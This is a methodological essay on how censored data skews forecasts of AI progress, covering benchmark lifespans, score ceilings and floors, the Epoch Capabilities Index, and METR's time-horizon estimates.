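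### Why newer benchmarks seem to fall faster

Leaving out unsolved benchmarks can by itself make newer benchmarks seem to be solved faster, as the list on Live in the Future illustrated. A short calculation shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose the hazard is a constant h, and the forecaster has watched each benchmark for c years. The density of solving times is he^(−ht), and the share solved within c years is 1 − e^(−hc). The mean time among the solved benchmarks is therefore

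∫₀ᶜ t·he^(−ht) dt / (1 − e^(−hc))

Integrating by parts turns the numerator into (1 − e^(−hc))/h − ce^(−hc). Dividing by the share solved gives

mean among the solved = 1/h − ce^(−hc)/(1 − e^(−hc))

The true mean is 1/h, so the second term is the bias. The table gives the result for true means of 5 years and 2.5 years. In the second case, systems solve benchmarks twice as fast.

| Years watched | Share solved (true mean 5) | Mean among the solved | Share solved (true mean 2.5) | Mean among the solved |
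|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.48 years | 33% | 0.47 years |
| 3 | 45% | 1.35 years | 70% | 1.21 years |
| 8 | 80% | 3.0 years | 96% | 2.2 years |
| 20 | 98% | 4.6 years | almost 100% | 2.5 years |

The true mean lifespan was 5 years for every release year, but solved benchmarks released eight years ago lasted 3.0 years on average, and those released three years ago lasted 1.35. On a chart of these averages by release year, lifespans would appear to fall by more than half.

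The averages also make a real change hard to detect. After three years of watching, doubling the speed lowers the mean time among solved benchmarks only from 1.35 to 1.21 years. When few benchmarks have had time to be solved, the mean is close to half of c whatever the hazard is. The share solved changes much more, rising from 45% to 70%, but a forecaster can't calculate it from a list of solved benchmarks alone.

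### Comparing release years at the same age

To test for real acceleration, a forecaster can group benchmarks into cohorts by release date, estimate a survival curve for each cohort with the unsolved benchmarks included, and compare the curves at the same age. If systems had solved 45% of the older cohort within three years of release and 70% of the newer cohort in the same time, that would be evidence of acceleration. Later results for the older cohort don't affect this comparison.

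Suppose three of the ten invented benchmarks came out within the last two years: the one solved after 1.5 years and the unsolved ones aged 1 and 2 years. The other seven are at least three years old. Among solved benchmarks, the recent one took 1.5 years and the older ones took 2.1 on average, so newer benchmarks seem to be solved in almost a third less time. With the unsolved benchmarks included, the hazards are nearly equal, at 0.22 a year for the newer group (one solution in 4.5 years of observation) and 0.20 a year for the older group (four in 20.5).

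The log-rank test formalizes this comparison. For each solved benchmark, it calculates the probability that the benchmark came from the newer cohort if only age mattered. At 1 year, three of the ten benchmarks under observation were new, so the expected number of new benchmarks solved is 0.3. At 1.5 years, two of eight were new, which adds 0.25, and at 2 years, one of seven was, which adds 0.14. No new benchmark had a longer record, so later solutions add nothing. The expected total is 0.69 and the actual number is one, which is no evidence of acceleration.

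The benchmarks that Deveci and Ataman collected allow a rough comparison of this kind. Models had passed 80% on three of the 18 benchmarks from 2025 and eight of the 16 from 2024. If releases were spread evenly, the 2025 benchmarks were about four months old on average and the 2024 ones about 14 months. A constant hazard equals −ln(share unsolved)/t, where t is the average age in months, which gives 0.046 a month for the 2025 benchmarks and 0.050 for the 2024 ones. These rates show no sign of acceleration between the two years, but the groups are too small and selective to rule it out.

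Differences in age can also distort other comparisons. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample of 60 benchmarks, the English-only ones were more often saturated than the multilingual ones, but they were also older, at 49 months on average compared with 33. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that age explains most of the difference in saturation.

Even a careful cohort comparison measures how quickly benchmarks are solved, not how quickly AI improves. Benchmark designers respond to better models by writing harder tests. If models improve twice as fast and the tests become correspondingly harder, the survival curves may not change at all. This matters a lot for forecasts of a fixed ability, but not much for predicting how long the next benchmark will last, provided designers keep adjusting in the same way.

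A forecaster can also calculate a solve rate for each calendar year by dividing the number of benchmarks solved that year by the total time that benchmarks were unsolved and under observation that year. A breakthrough in 2024 would then appear as a high 2024 rate across old and new benchmarks, whereas separate curves for each cohort would show it at different benchmark ages.

### A well-known chart of benchmark lifespans

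Research papers often claim that benchmarks are being solved faster than before. *Dynatask* (2022), which describes software for building benchmarks, treats this as clear evidence that the field needs a more sustainable way to make them. Much of the cited evidence comes from a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) that plots the best scores on popular benchmarks over time. The paper concludes that models once needed decades to surpass human performance but now routinely do so within a few years.

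*Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a blog post, gives lifespans from the chart. Models took more than 15 years to beat people on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Switchboard (speech recognition on recorded telephone calls), but only about a year on GLUE (language-understanding tasks) and SQuAD 2.0 (a reading test). When GLUE came out in 2018, its makers thought existing methods could not solve it.

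The chart puts every benchmark on the same scale. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by some of the same researchers, explains that they set the best baseline in the original benchmark paper to −1 and human performance to 0. If the baseline was 60% and people scored 90%, a model that scores 75% is at −0.5. A curve that ends below zero is therefore a right-censored benchmark. The chart includes these benchmarks, but readers leave them out if they look only at how long the curves took to reach zero.

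Popularity also affects which benchmarks appear, and it probably exaggerates the trend. A chart from 2021 could show a lifespan of at most three years for a benchmark from 2018. Among much older benchmarks, those that researchers kept using for 15 years had more time to become famous than any that models beat in two years. The chart could therefore show longer lifespans for older benchmarks even if the typical lifespan had stayed the same.

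Selection is unlikely to explain the whole change, though. If the mean wait had stayed at 15 years with a constant hazard, models would have solved only 1 − e^(−1/15), or about 6%, of benchmarks within a year of release. They beat GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 in about a year and, according to Contextual AI, beat GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, even sooner. Three such cases would imply about 47 benchmarks of similar standing from those years, nearly all of which lasted longer. That is hard to believe if the three were prominent before models beat them, but less so if they became prominent partly because models beat them, since researchers were releasing hundreds of language benchmarks. Most likely, lifespans did fall, but by less than the chart shows.

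These sources do include some unsolved benchmarks. Kiela and colleagues mention ANLI, for which people wrote sentences designed to mislead models about whether one statement follows from another. The best models could not exceed 50% on its later rounds. ANLI was only about a year old, so it would have had little effect on an estimate, but a survival analysis should include it. In the 2023 update, BIG-Bench Hard was the only language benchmark on which models were still well short of human performance. The update describes the newer curves as slightly less steep than those for GLUE and SuperGLUE, partly because the benchmarks were harder and partly because researchers had begun to test models with few or no worked examples of the task.

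Stanford's AI Index selects benchmarks more directly. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the Index's steering committee says that the team analysed some 50 benchmarks and published just over 20. Progress on most of them had been so small that year that the team left some out. Parli interprets the slowdown as saturation, which is plausible for ImageNet, where the best accuracy rose by 0.1 points from 91%. But a benchmark stuck at 50% would also show little progress, and leaving it out would remove the kind of case that a lifespan estimate needs. Without a list of the omitted benchmarks, nobody can tell how much the omissions affected the Index's picture of progress.

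A benchmark can also remain unsolved despite fast progress. In a summary of the 2026 Index, the United Nations University reports that models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam. If a score of 80% counts as solving it, the exam was still unsolved in November 2026, almost two years after its release.

### The missing survival analysis

Nobody appears to have published a survival analysis of how long AI benchmarks last. In the nearest study, Akhtar and colleagues used regression and found that a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent associations with saturation, but their data are a snapshot and don't include how long saturation took. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* uses survival analysis with a constant hazard, but it models AI agents failing partway through a task.

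The largest existing dataset is not quite enough to answer this question. Ott and colleagues tracked scores on thousands of benchmarks but had no human baseline for most of them, so they measured each gain as a share of the distance between the first and the last record score. On that scale every benchmark ends at 100%, whether models mastered it or barely improved, so none can count as unsolved.

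A proper analysis would have to start from a list of benchmarks chosen without regard to what happened to them later, such as every benchmark paper accepted at certain conferences in a given period. A list of benchmarks that are popular today would not qualify. For each benchmark, researchers would need the release date and a threshold fixed in advance, such as the human score in the original paper. For a solved benchmark, they would also need the dates of the last serious attempt below the threshold and the first result above it, since the true date lies between them. For an unsolved one, they would need the date of the last serious attempt and, if testing stopped, the reason.

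The Kaplan–Meier estimate would give the typical lifespan from these data. Researchers could use a Cox model to separate the effects of release year, subject and question format, since it estimates how much each property multiplies the hazard. *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) lists both methods among the most common for censored data.

The analysis would need about 65 solved benchmarks across two equally large cohorts to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled hazard, based on a standard formula for the log-rank test. Deveci and Ataman's collection has only 27. Ott and colleagues had 1,935 benchmarks with results at three or more dates, which would probably be enough if someone added the thresholds and checked when people last seriously attempted each one.

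## Does fitting a trend to scores avoid the problem?

Fitting a trend to scores only partly avoids the problem. The trend can use unsolved benchmarks, but scores are censored near a benchmark's ceiling and floor.

Fitting a trend to scores still gives a more precise estimate of when an unsolved benchmark will be solved. Suppose a benchmark has a threshold of 90%, and the best score rose from 20% to 60% in two years. A list of solution dates omits it. A survival analysis records that its time to threshold is longer than 24 months. A straight line through the scores rises 20 points a year and reaches 90% after another 18 months. That precision depends on an assumption about the shape of the curve, which ceilings and floors can make badly wrong.

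### Scores that stop at a ceiling

Suppose true ability starts at 40 and rises 20 points a year, but the benchmark tops out at 95. Ability above 100 here means the score a model would get if someone added harder questions to the test.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ability | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Score | 40 | 60 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The usual way to fit a line is least squares, which gives the slope

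b = Σ(t − t̄)(s − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the year, s is the score, and t̄ and s̄ are their averages. For these scores the slope is 197.5/17.5, or 11.3 points a year instead of 20. If the forecast concerns an ability of 200, the true date is year 8, but the fitted line doesn't get there until after year 13. Collecting more data makes this worse. Another year at 95 would lower the slope to 8.9, although ability had kept rising as fast as before.

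The highest score a model can actually achieve on a benchmark is hard to determine. Faulty questions can lower it well below 100%, as they probably did on SWE-bench Verified, but a model can still guess the answers marked correct on some of them.

Dropping the scores at the ceiling would fix the invented example, because the first three scores lie exactly on the true line. Real scores vary with luck and test setup, so dropping the highest ones biases the rest downward. If models of a certain ability score 94 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, those that stay below 95 average only about 90.6, because the cutoff removes the models that got lucky.

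### The Tobit model

The economist James Tobin published a better method in 1958, for household spending on durable goods, where many households spend exactly nothing. The Tobit model assumes that ability follows a line with random error, y = a + bt + e, and that the observed score is y or the ceiling c, whichever is lower. A score at the ceiling then counts as "at least c". The likelihood has the same form as for censored waiting times:

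L = ∏ (1/σ) φ((sᵢ − a − btᵢ)/σ) × ∏ [1 − Φ((c − a − btᵢ)/σ)]

The first product covers scores below the ceiling, and the second covers scores at the ceiling. φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions, and σ is the standard deviation of the error.

With σ set at 5 points, the true line has about 4,500 times the likelihood of the least-squares line. The least-squares line predicts a score of 83 in year 3, which makes a ceiling score that year very unlikely. The best Tobit slope is about 20.8, slightly above 20 because a steeper line makes the ceiling score in year 3 a little more likely. With that slope, ability reaches 200 at year 7.7.

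The Tobit model requires a known ceiling, normally distributed errors of constant size, and a trend that continues unchanged above the ceiling. The last assumption matters most for a forecast. If ability had stalled at 100 after year 3, or grown twice as fast, the next three scores would all still be 95. The estimate of ability in those years therefore comes almost entirely from the first three scores and the assumption of a straight line.

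Benchmark scores also rarely cluster at one exact value. As a model improves, it fails fewer of the remaining questions, so its score gradually approaches the ceiling. The Tobit model would treat 94.2 and 94.8 as exact measurements of ability, so the small gap between them would count as slow progress. A curve that flattens gradually fits such data better.

### Floors and flat benchmarks

Floors cause the same problem. Ho and colleagues write that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the floor is about 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

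Suppose ability rises by 20 points a year, from −40 in year 0 to 60 in year 5, but scores cannot fall below zero. The yearly scores are then 0, 0, 0, 20, 40 and 60. A line fitted to these scores has a slope of 12.6 instead of 20 and reaches 90 at year 8.1 instead of 6.5. A forecaster in year 2 would have seen three zeros and had no upward trend to extend, even though models would reach 90 four and a half years later.

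For its index of WeirdML results, a test in which models write machine-learning code, Epoch AI corrects for floors and ceilings by rescaling each score:

p = max(0, (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate))

With a guessing rate of 25% and a maximum of 95%, rescaling turns a raw score of 60% into 50%. This makes different tests comparable in the middle of their range, but it cannot recover progress at the ends. For example, every score at or below the guessing rate still becomes zero.

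*The Benchmark Ceiling*, a May 2026 working paper by Esposito and Zhang, describes the loss of information more generally. It treats a question's power to separate models as highest when its difficulty matches the ability of the best current systems, and lower when the question is easier or harder. In a logistic model, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. At p = 95%, that is less than a fifth of its value at 50%.

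Forecasters often leave out flat benchmarks because they have no trend to fit. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) assembles scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks but reports growth curves for only five, each with a series of seven to ten best scores. This selection can be sensible for describing growth. But if a forecaster averages the slopes of benchmarks that moved and applies the result to one that hasn't, the forecast date will probably be too early. Ceilings and floors within a single fitted line cause the opposite error, making the date too late.

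### The upper limit of a growth curve

Many forecasters use an S-shaped curve instead of a line, most often the logistic:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The score s(t) rises towards an upper limit L, k sets how fast it rises, and t₀ is the date at which the score is half of L. The choice of L can move the forecast by years. In the earlier example, the score rose from 20% to 60% in two years. The next table shows the results of fitting a curve through those two scores for several values of L.

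| Assumed upper limit | Further years to 80% | Further years to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 92% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.4 | never |

The scores so far are not enough to tell which limit is right. Halfway between the two observations, the curve with a limit of 100% is at 38.0% and the one with a limit of 92% is at 38.6%, a gap much smaller than ordinary variation between test runs. The choice of limit barely changes the date for 80% but greatly changes the date for 90%, so a forecast is more robust when its threshold is well below any plausible limit.

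Krakauer's fits show how weakly real data can constrain a curve's upper limit. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the best logistic curve has an upper limit of 94%, so it never reaches a threshold of 95%. But the fit uses only seven data points. Krakauer compares the curves using AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The logistic scored 25.9, a differently shaped S-curve (the Gompertz) 26.1, and a straight line 27.0. Differences this small mean very little, and the straight line would pass 95%.

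For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the selected curve has an upper limit of 104%, which no model can score. For two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the selected curve is a straight line, which has no upper limit. Checking a sample of the questions for errors is a better way to set the limit than fitting it to the scores. A forecaster who can't do that should report the forecast date under each of several limits.

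### Joining benchmarks into one scale

A more ambitious remedy is to combine many benchmarks, so that harder ones take over as easier ones reach their ceilings. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

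score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together from the scores, without using data on release dates or computing power.

Models that took several benchmarks provide the links. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scored 73% on a hard one, and neither took the other's test. A third model took both and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. To keep the arithmetic simple, set both slopes to 1. Then C − D = ln(score/(1 − score)), which gives the following steps:

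- If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, the old model has capability 0 and the third model has capability 2.
- The third model is 1 unit below the hard benchmark, so that benchmark has difficulty 3.
- The new model is 1 unit above the hard benchmark, so it has capability 4.

The old and new models are therefore 4 units apart, although they never took the same test. Comparing their raw scores of 50% and 73% would have made the improvement look small.

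Benchmarks differ in slope as well as difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4 on the index, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At a steady 14 points a year, that takes two and a half years on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI. A rapid climb on one benchmark may therefore reflect its narrow range of difficulty rather than faster progress.

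This method corrects much of the distortion from ceiling and floor effects. Old benchmarks stay in the index and help to place early models, while new ones distinguish between the latest models. The method also uses unsolved benchmarks and those that developers have stopped reporting, as long as enough models were tested on them.

### Where censoring remains in the index

The index leaves out skills that nobody has turned into a benchmark and benchmarks that few people have run. Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, with scores that fit between 0 and 1. If AI is progressing slowly on the skills left out, the index will overstate general progress.

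Links can also rest on little data. The version in Ho and colleagues' paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible combinations were missing. (Epoch AI's *Overview* gives 41 benchmarks for a more recent version.) In the example with three models, suppose the third model's developer had trained it specially for the hard benchmark and it scored 50% instead of 27%. The benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall from 3 to 2, and the new model's estimated capability from 4 to 3, even though its own score hadn't changed. Such errors partly cancel when there are many linking models.

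Most models score near zero on the hardest benchmarks, where the curve is flat, and Ho and colleagues think this probably makes the estimated difficulty of these benchmarks too high. A forecast of when models will solve such a benchmark would then be too late. At 14 points a year, an overestimate of 7 points delays the forecast date by six months.

The index also depends on how perfect scores are treated. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The new version can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of replacement affects the results, as Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian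 ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A perfect score gives no reason to choose 99.9% over 99% or 99.99%, but the formula treats the chosen figure as an exact result, and so favours a particular level of ability above the benchmark's difficulty. A Tobit-style treatment would instead use the probability of scoring 99.9% or more, which keeps rising with ability.

The index also requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after the adjustment for guessing and ceilings. This excludes models that the benchmarks can't measure accurately. But it could also exclude the best models, because a future model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would have no index value until Epoch AI added harder tests.

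The uncertainty is already larger for the most capable models. In Epoch AI's trend data, the 90% interval for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, is about 3 points wide. For Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, it is more than 6 points wide, which is equivalent to over five months of progress at the recent rate. This is probably because fewer available benchmarks are hard enough to measure the newer model's capability.

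### The current level and trend

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top. The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. Extending the faster trend from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026 gives about 168 by the release of Fable 5.2, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Some of that lead may come from refitting the index, which can change a model's value even if its own scores stay the same. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*,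 Lee had given Astra 166, three points below its value in November.

Lee's breakdown also shows differences between domains that a single number leaves out. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. The software score would be a better basis for a forecast about automated programming, if enough benchmarks support it.

In the one useful check so far on forecasting with the index, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the best models' scores up to September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The line slightly underestimated progress because reasoning models arrived just after the data ended. They deliberately chose an unfavourable cutoff date, so the small error is encouraging, but a single year is a weak test.

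### Epoch's test for acceleration

A forecaster has to decide whether the slope has changed. At 6 points a year, a rise of 28 points takes almost five years, and at 14 points a year it takes two. Ho and colleagues first tested for a single bend in the trend, which they counted as an acceleration if the slope at least doubled. In simulated data with a real doubling and moderate noise, the test detected the change within two or three months. But it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. On the real scores, it found a bend in April 2024, where the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the cutoff.

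In April 2026 Epoch AI used a stricter approach. It tested how well eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, used it to predict the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process.

A curve that allowed progress to speed up did better than a single straight line on three of four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). The best predictions came from using one line for reasoning models and another for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test can't establish how fast progress will be in future. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of WeirdML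 scores from before reasoning models, and that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models intensively. The evidence for acceleration is good in those fields but much weaker for skills that are harder to check.

### The objection that the units aren't equal

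Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, so talk of steady or accelerating progress has no firm meaning. On a scale with equal units, a step from 130 to 140 would be the same amount of improvement as one from 160 to 170. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test scores 50% more than someone who gets four, but that doesn't show they are 50% better at maths.

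Item response theory only appears to solve this, because its equal spacing comes from the logistic formula. With a slope of 1, the formula places a model that scores 27% one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% two units above it. Other formulas give different spacing and can fit just as well. Lewis cites a comparison in Ho and colleagues' paper, where a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic explained 86.4%.

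The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. For example, someone could replace each capability C with 2^(C/10), which doubles with every 10-point rise in C, and adjust the formula to match. Every predicted benchmark score would stay the same, but a straight trend would become an exponential one.

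Lewis applies the objection to the acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. They could have weighted the index towards those skills and made progress look faster. As evidence, Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, has a shallow slope.

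This evidence is suggestive, but Lewis acknowledges another possible explanation. Most of the models tested are recent, so they score near the ceiling on old benchmarks, which alone could make those benchmarks' estimated slopes too shallow. The newer benchmarks could also be genuinely steeper without distorting the index, since the formula allows for differences in slope. Lewis did not refit the index on only the older or newer benchmarks, reasoning that sparser data might hide a real change.

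Epoch AI holds that the index's scale is linear "in theory", so that a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, and that a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. It accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. For example, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

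Forecasters don't need the units to be equal to say when a model passed a given level, because the date is the same in any units that preserve the order. Units matter only when a forecaster extends a trend beyond the data. Suppose an index rose from 146 to 160 to 174 over two years, and the threshold is 188. A straight line on the index reaches the threshold in one more year. In the doubling units, a straight line through the first and last values takes almost four more years. But that line puts the middle value at about 166 instead of 160, which is a reason to prefer the original units.

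A forecaster therefore needs a scale on which past trends predicted later scores. Epoch AI's tests on unseen data are the right kind of evidence for that, but they can't guarantee that the scale will keep working when the benchmarks change. If new benchmarks cover different skills, the trend's slope may change even if models improve as before.

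## How much does censoring change METR's time-horizon trend?

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. This makes its time horizons too short but barely changes how fast they grow. In a reanalysis published in November 2026, counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. That brings the forecast date for a fixed threshold, such as a 100-hour horizon, forward by one to two months at the current pace. The shortage of very long tasks causes far more uncertainty, because by early 2026 the best models could already do many of the longest tasks in the suite.

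### How METR calculates a horizon

METR's original study used about 170 tasks. The next version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt each task, typically about four times in all. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. Each AI model attempts each task, usually eight times, and METR fits the model's success curve to the results. The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates, and its slope gives the doubling time.

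Alexander Barry sets out the success curve in a March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. It is equivalent to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, that is about 1.2 hours.

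Censoring affects this calculation through the dropped failures and in two other ways. When a task has no usable human times, a researcher or outside expert estimates its length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%. And when a model can do most of the longest tasks, METR lacks the harder tasks it would need to find the length at which the model's success rate drops below 50%.

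### Counting the failed attempts

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, wrote in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026) that METR dropped failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He accepted that treating those attempts as censored would increase the estimated task lengths.

METR's reason is weaker than it looks, because censored methods work best when people stop for reasons unrelated to the task. Someone who stops after eight hours because of a family emergency has still worked for eight hours without finishing. The reason is stronger for someone who misreads an instruction and submits a wrong answer after an hour. That person might have needed only five more minutes, but a censored model would treat them as having the same remaining time as anyone else still working after an hour, and so would overestimate how long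 the task takes.

An invented example shows the size of the correction. Three people complete a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and a fourth gives up. Barry estimates that about 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. If times follow a lognormal distribution with that spread, the most likely length is as follows.

| Treatment of the fourth person | Estimated length of the task |
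|---|---|
| Dropped | 4.0 hours |
| Gave up after 8 hours, counted as finished then | 4.8 hours |
| Gave up after 8 hours, censored | 5.4 hours |
| Gave up after 1 hour, censored | 4.1 hours |

The failure after eight hours raises the task's estimated length by 35%, while the one after an hour hardly changes it, because most people would still have been working at that point. The correction therefore depends on both how many people failed and how long they worked before failing.

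Barry listed accounting for human failures among the changes too complicated for the March note. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for them, and for the uncertainty in task lengths based on few attempts or on estimates. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

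*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the failures differently, comparing models with people's success rates instead of a fixed 50%. If people complete 40% of 16-hour tasks and a model completes 45%, the model is ahead of them, even though its 50% horizon is below 16 hours. The paper projected that models would reach human level on this measure in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR has given the human success rates little weight because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. This is a serious problem for the comparison, since a low human success rate might reflect the pay rather than the difficulty of the tasks. It matters less for a censored estimate of task length, provided that the people who gave up would have taken about as long as those who kept going.

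### From longer horizons to earlier dates

If a correction multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the trend line moves up without changing its slope. It then reaches a given number of hours earlier by

months earlier = doubling time × log₂(factor)

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR's older estimate was seven months. The table shows the shift for both doubling times.

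| Change to the human times | Factor | Shift at 3.6 months | Shift at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures counted, low end | 1.28 | 1.3 months | 2.5 months |
| Failures counted, high end | 1.47 | 2.0 months | 3.9 months |
| Arithmetic instead of geometric mean | about 1.25 | 1.2 months | 2.3 months |
| Systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |

The third row comes from Kwa, who notes that the arithmetic mean would make the average times about 25% longer. The choice of average therefore matters almost as much as counting the failures. The last row comes from ErnestScribbler and can be an increase or a decrease. It would apply if, for instance, METR's participants were consistently faster or slower than the professionals a forecaster has in mind.

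The best public models reached a horizon of 27 hours in the November 2026 update, so they need another 2.6 doublings to reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about nine and a half months, until September 2027. If counting failures raised the 27 hours by 28–47%, the date would move up to July or early August. The doubling time matters much more here than counting failures, since at seven months per doubling the wait from 27 hours would be about 18 months.

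These shifts apply only to thresholds fixed in hours. Suppose the forecast is about a particular task that METR has rated at 20 hours. If counting failures makes both this task and the models' horizons 40% longer, the task's rating rises to 28 hours, and models reach it on the same date as before. Forecasters therefore need to make the correction when their threshold comes from outside METR's data, such as a month of work, but mostly not when it is a task from METR's own suite.

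### Why the doubling time hardly moves

Counting failures would shorten the doubling time if people gave up mostly on long tasks. But the horizons cover such a wide range that even a correction larger for long tasks has little effect on the slope.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours, which is 180 times as long, or 7.5 doublings. If counting failures raised GPT-4's horizon by 28% and Opus 4.6's by 47%, the gap would grow by only 0.2 doublings, so the doubling time would shrink by less than 3%.

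ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that could matter more. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this and has asked METR for it. Stronger people would finish faster than typical professionals, so the long tasks would appear too short compared with the easy ones. If the people on 8-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on 1-minute tasks, and the difference grew steadily in between, the range from the 1-minute tasks to the 8-hour tasks would really contain 9.9 doublings instead of 8.9. Models would have crossed that range in the same time, so a 3.6-month doubling time would really be about 3.2 months.

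Kwa argues that errors in task length would hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000. Errors in the length of long tasks have a larger effect on estimates of recent growth, because recent models cover a narrower range. Kwa also passes on a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. If the estimates for these tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025.

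The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, or 4.8 doublings. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, the true rise was 3.8 doublings, and the doubling time is about 27% longer. Over the full 10,000-fold rise in horizons, the same error would lengthen the doubling time by about 8%. The evidence for recent acceleration is therefore more sensitive to this kind of error than the evidence for long-run exponential growth.

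### Tasks whose length is only an estimate

If everyone who tried a task failed, their times provide only a lower bound on its length, and METR uses an estimate instead. Barry checked METR's estimates on tasks that also had successful human times. About 80% were within a factor of four of the true length, which is less accurate than using the time from a single successful attempt.

These errors tend to make the longest estimates too long, because there are more short tasks to overestimate than long tasks to underestimate. Suppose 40 tasks really take 8 hours and 10 take 32 hours, and each estimate is equally likely to be half or double the true figure. METR would then label 25 tasks as 16 hours long, but 20 of those would really take 8 hours. A model that solves many of the "16-hour" tasks would then appear more capable than it is.

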